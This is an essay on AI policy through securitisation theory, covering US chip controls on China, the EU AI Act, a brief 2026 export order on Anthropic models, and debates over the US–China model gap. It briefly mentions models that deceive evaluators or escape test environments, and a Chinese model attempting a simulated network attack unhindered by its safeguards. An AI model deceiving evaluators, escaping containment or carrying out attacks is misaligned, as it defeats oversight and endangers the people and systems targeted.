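Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They set aside whether a threat is real and ask what happens when officials call something a security issue. An official claims that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the government can do things it could not otherwise justify, such as acting quickly, keeping its reasons secret and cutting short public debate. If the audience rejects the claim, the official has only attempted to securitise the issue. Buzan and his colleagues generally regarded securitisation as a failure of normal politics.

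A government can act more quickly and secretly alone than with a rival. An export rule can take effect within days, but a treaty needs the rival's consent and often requires inspections that reveal what security officials prefer to hide.

But in this theory, whether emergency measures target a rival depends on what officials name as the threat. Denying China chips is an obvious response to advanced AI in Chinese hands, but a response to AI that nobody can control would have to include American laboratories. Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritisation" for claims of a threat to more than one state or to humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto that appeals on behalf of humanity tend to fail when the great powers consider each other the more urgent danger, and the Baruch Plan fits his argument well.

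### Three responses to a security threat

Governments that believe AI is dangerous can restrain themselves, agree with others on mutual restraint, or deny the technology to someone else, and these responses differ in who gives something up.

| Response | Who gives something up | Does it need the rival's consent? | Earlier example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | The government's own forces or companies | No | Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons (1969) | EU safety duties for developers of the most capable models (2025) |
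| Mutual restraint | Both sides | Yes | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | None that binds; the Lima and Shenzhen understandings are statements |
| Denial | Mainly the state that cannot buy | No | Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc | US chip controls (since 2022) |

Some rules combine mutual restraint with controls on others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neighbours without nuclear weapons all agree not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers keep their own weapons and deny them to others.

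The objection is well supported for AI. On the scale of position changes, the United States has reached implementation in denying chips to China, with licences and penalties, but on mutual restraint it has hardly gone beyond statements. Denying chips costs American chipmakers sales, but it does not restrict the government's own armed forces or AI laboratories.

### From CoCom to the November rule

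The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on common lists, and any one of them could block an exception. Some goods still got through. In the 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-guided milling equipment, which American officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines.

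CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar is not aimed at any particular country, and each of its 42 members decides on its own exports. Its members include Russia but not China. All members must agree to change the control lists, so Russia can block additions. Since 2024, the United States and several allies have worked around this by adopting similar controls on advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

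Under the American chip controls of 2022, Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new rule that closes this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company with headquarters in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty on superintelligence. The United States now controls Chinese companies' access to computing at a scale close to the one the treaty's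 supporters want for everybody, but sets no such limit for American companies.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned recipients are exempt but must report monthly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. Washington had never enforced that control, but an administration worried mainly about terrorists would have had reason to keep it.

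National security was not the only motive. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department wanted to show firmness after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before meetings. Katten said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI dialogue with China, so the same part of the administration is pursuing both controls and talks. After Shenzhen, he told an interviewer that the administration had curtailed remote access and that the limits on chips would stay (The Straits Times).

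### Security rules at home

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's targeting system is later adapted for civilian policing, the Act applies to the new use. The exclusion has more to do with the division of powers within the EU than with any emergency, since the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Still, a company selling software to rank job applicants has duties under the Act that the maker of a military targeting system does not.

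The same law does put some duties on developers for security reasons. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's code of practice lists help with chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks among those risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Legislators passed both laws through ordinary, public procedures.

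The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 looks much more like securitisation. On 12 June, the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The company said that the letter did not explain the concern in detail, that officials had described only verbally one limited way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models had the same capability. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

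The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). For eighteen days, then, an American company needed the government's approval to offer its main product to the public. Most of what is known about the officials' reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making those reasons look weak.

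The case counts partly against the objection, because an administration that opposes AI regulation restrained an American developer, at considerable cost, within days of the model's release. But it used a tool designed to deny access and defined the danger by nationality, even though an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw. A rule about what models may do would have covered both foreign and American users.

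China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. In The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao notes that a newer Chinese safety framework lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. Neither government has given outside evaluators a legal right to monitor a model throughout its training.

### Abiri's reply

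In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that winning brings more safety than hasty development takes away.

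On the first, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, openly published models, leaks and researchers who change employers. Once a capability exists, rivals can copy it, so a country that skips precautions accepts lasting risks for an advantage of a few months.

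His evidence on the burden of regulation is mixed. In one pilot programme, 67 per cent of companies said that the American government's voluntary risk framework had streamlined their reviews, but this is weak evidence about the burden of a binding framework. He also notes that European investment in AI grew by 80 per cent in 2024 despite the AI Act, but hardly any of the Act's duties applied that year, so the growth is weak evidence about their burden too. His Chinese example suggests that regulation can be a heavy burden. He writes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months to show that China regulates too. If a lead lasts only months, such a delay could use up most of it.

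Abiri argues against the third assumption over three periods. In the near term, he argues, deregulation removes the labelling, disclosure and liability rules that make disinformation and fraud harder. Over one to three years, it weakens the screening that keeps AI from helping people make biological weapons. In the longer term, racing states may deploy systems they cannot control or recall. One of his examples is wrong, because he says that Meta's Llama 3 leaked. Meta released that model openly, and it was the first LLaMA that leaked. His broader argument is sound for harms that a country's own companies could cause or enable. In the earlier example of two states, he is saying that each gives up little enough by regulating that it can do so alone.

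Abiri's argument is therefore a good case against deregulation but a weak one against denying technology to rivals. A government could regulate its own laboratories strictly and still refuse to sell chips to China. Abiri himself includes stronger export controls among the measures that experts recommend for countering AI-assisted biological weapons.

### How long American leads last

Abiri's figures imply that the gap was closing by about 0.6 percentage points a month, which would have eliminated it by the middle of 2025. But the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, although the two countries had swapped the lead several times in between.

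Percentages like these are hard to interpret. Stanford's come from a leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, and its scores have no natural zero. A lead of 1.7 per cent at a score of about 1,400 is 24 points, which means people preferred the American model about 53 per cent of the time. Most people cannot judge answers to the hardest problems, so a small gap in preference can hide a larger gap in ability.

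Measuring the gap in time avoids some of this difficulty. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

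Estimates conflict on whether the gap is widening. CAISI saw it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed it holding steady, and suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on one benchmark had shrunk from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls.

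Abiri is therefore right that leads last for months but wrong to suggest that they disappear, because American companies have kept building something new before their rivals finish copying the last model. David Sacks, the White House adviser, drew the opposite lesson from China's progress and said that the United States could not risk slowing down with excessive regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The two men disagree about how much a seven-month lead matters. It helps defenders a good deal if they use it to repair software before attackers obtain similar tools, but it does not protect them for long.

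*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Its developer planned to publish the weights within days. Denying chips to China may have kept Kimi K3 behind the best American models, but it does not stop criminals anywhere from downloading the model once the weights are public.

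### Whether denial undermines restraint

Chinese officials say the American controls have little to do with security. The day after the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of "economic coercion" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). In the language of Buzan and his colleagues, China was rejecting the American attempt to securitise chips. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Guo repeated the complaint on 23 November, after the summit (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*). These statements are also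 bargaining positions. China invoked its own national security when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and it tried to apply those controls to goods made abroad.

The controls also affect how Beijing interprets proposals for restraint. In September, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow the development of advanced AI and about Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman took no position on a slowdown and replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao notes that Amodei had paired the slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. He expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such proposals as well as their safety benefits.

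A leader can slow down more safely if its rival is far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the states that race regardless of the danger are mostly those that are nearly level. Chip controls on China could therefore give the United States enough confidence to restrain itself. But they also give China less reason to agree to a pause, which would freeze it in a position that it blames on those controls. After four years, the controls have not led Washington to slow its own companies.

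Denial and restraint did work together in nuclear policy. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then met in London and agreed on common conditions for their sales. By jointly denying the technology to others, the two superpowers reinforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had sponsored.

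CoCom is a closer parallel to the chip controls because it was aimed at the main rival. It operated throughout the Cold War, including when Washington and Moscow signed their treaties on missile defence and medium-range missiles, so restricting a rival's access to technology evidently did not make agreement impossible. But the Soviet Union had built its missile forces in spite of CoCom, and by 1972 it negotiated as a rough equal. American chip controls make that kind of equality harder for China to reach because they restrict the chips it needs to compete in AI.

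The two policies could support each other more directly if the United States and China jointly kept dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists, as they discussed in Beijing in May. The November rule already pushes foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers and to keep records. A mutual agreement would need similar records, but China would accept them as a common safeguard only if American customers underwent the same checks.
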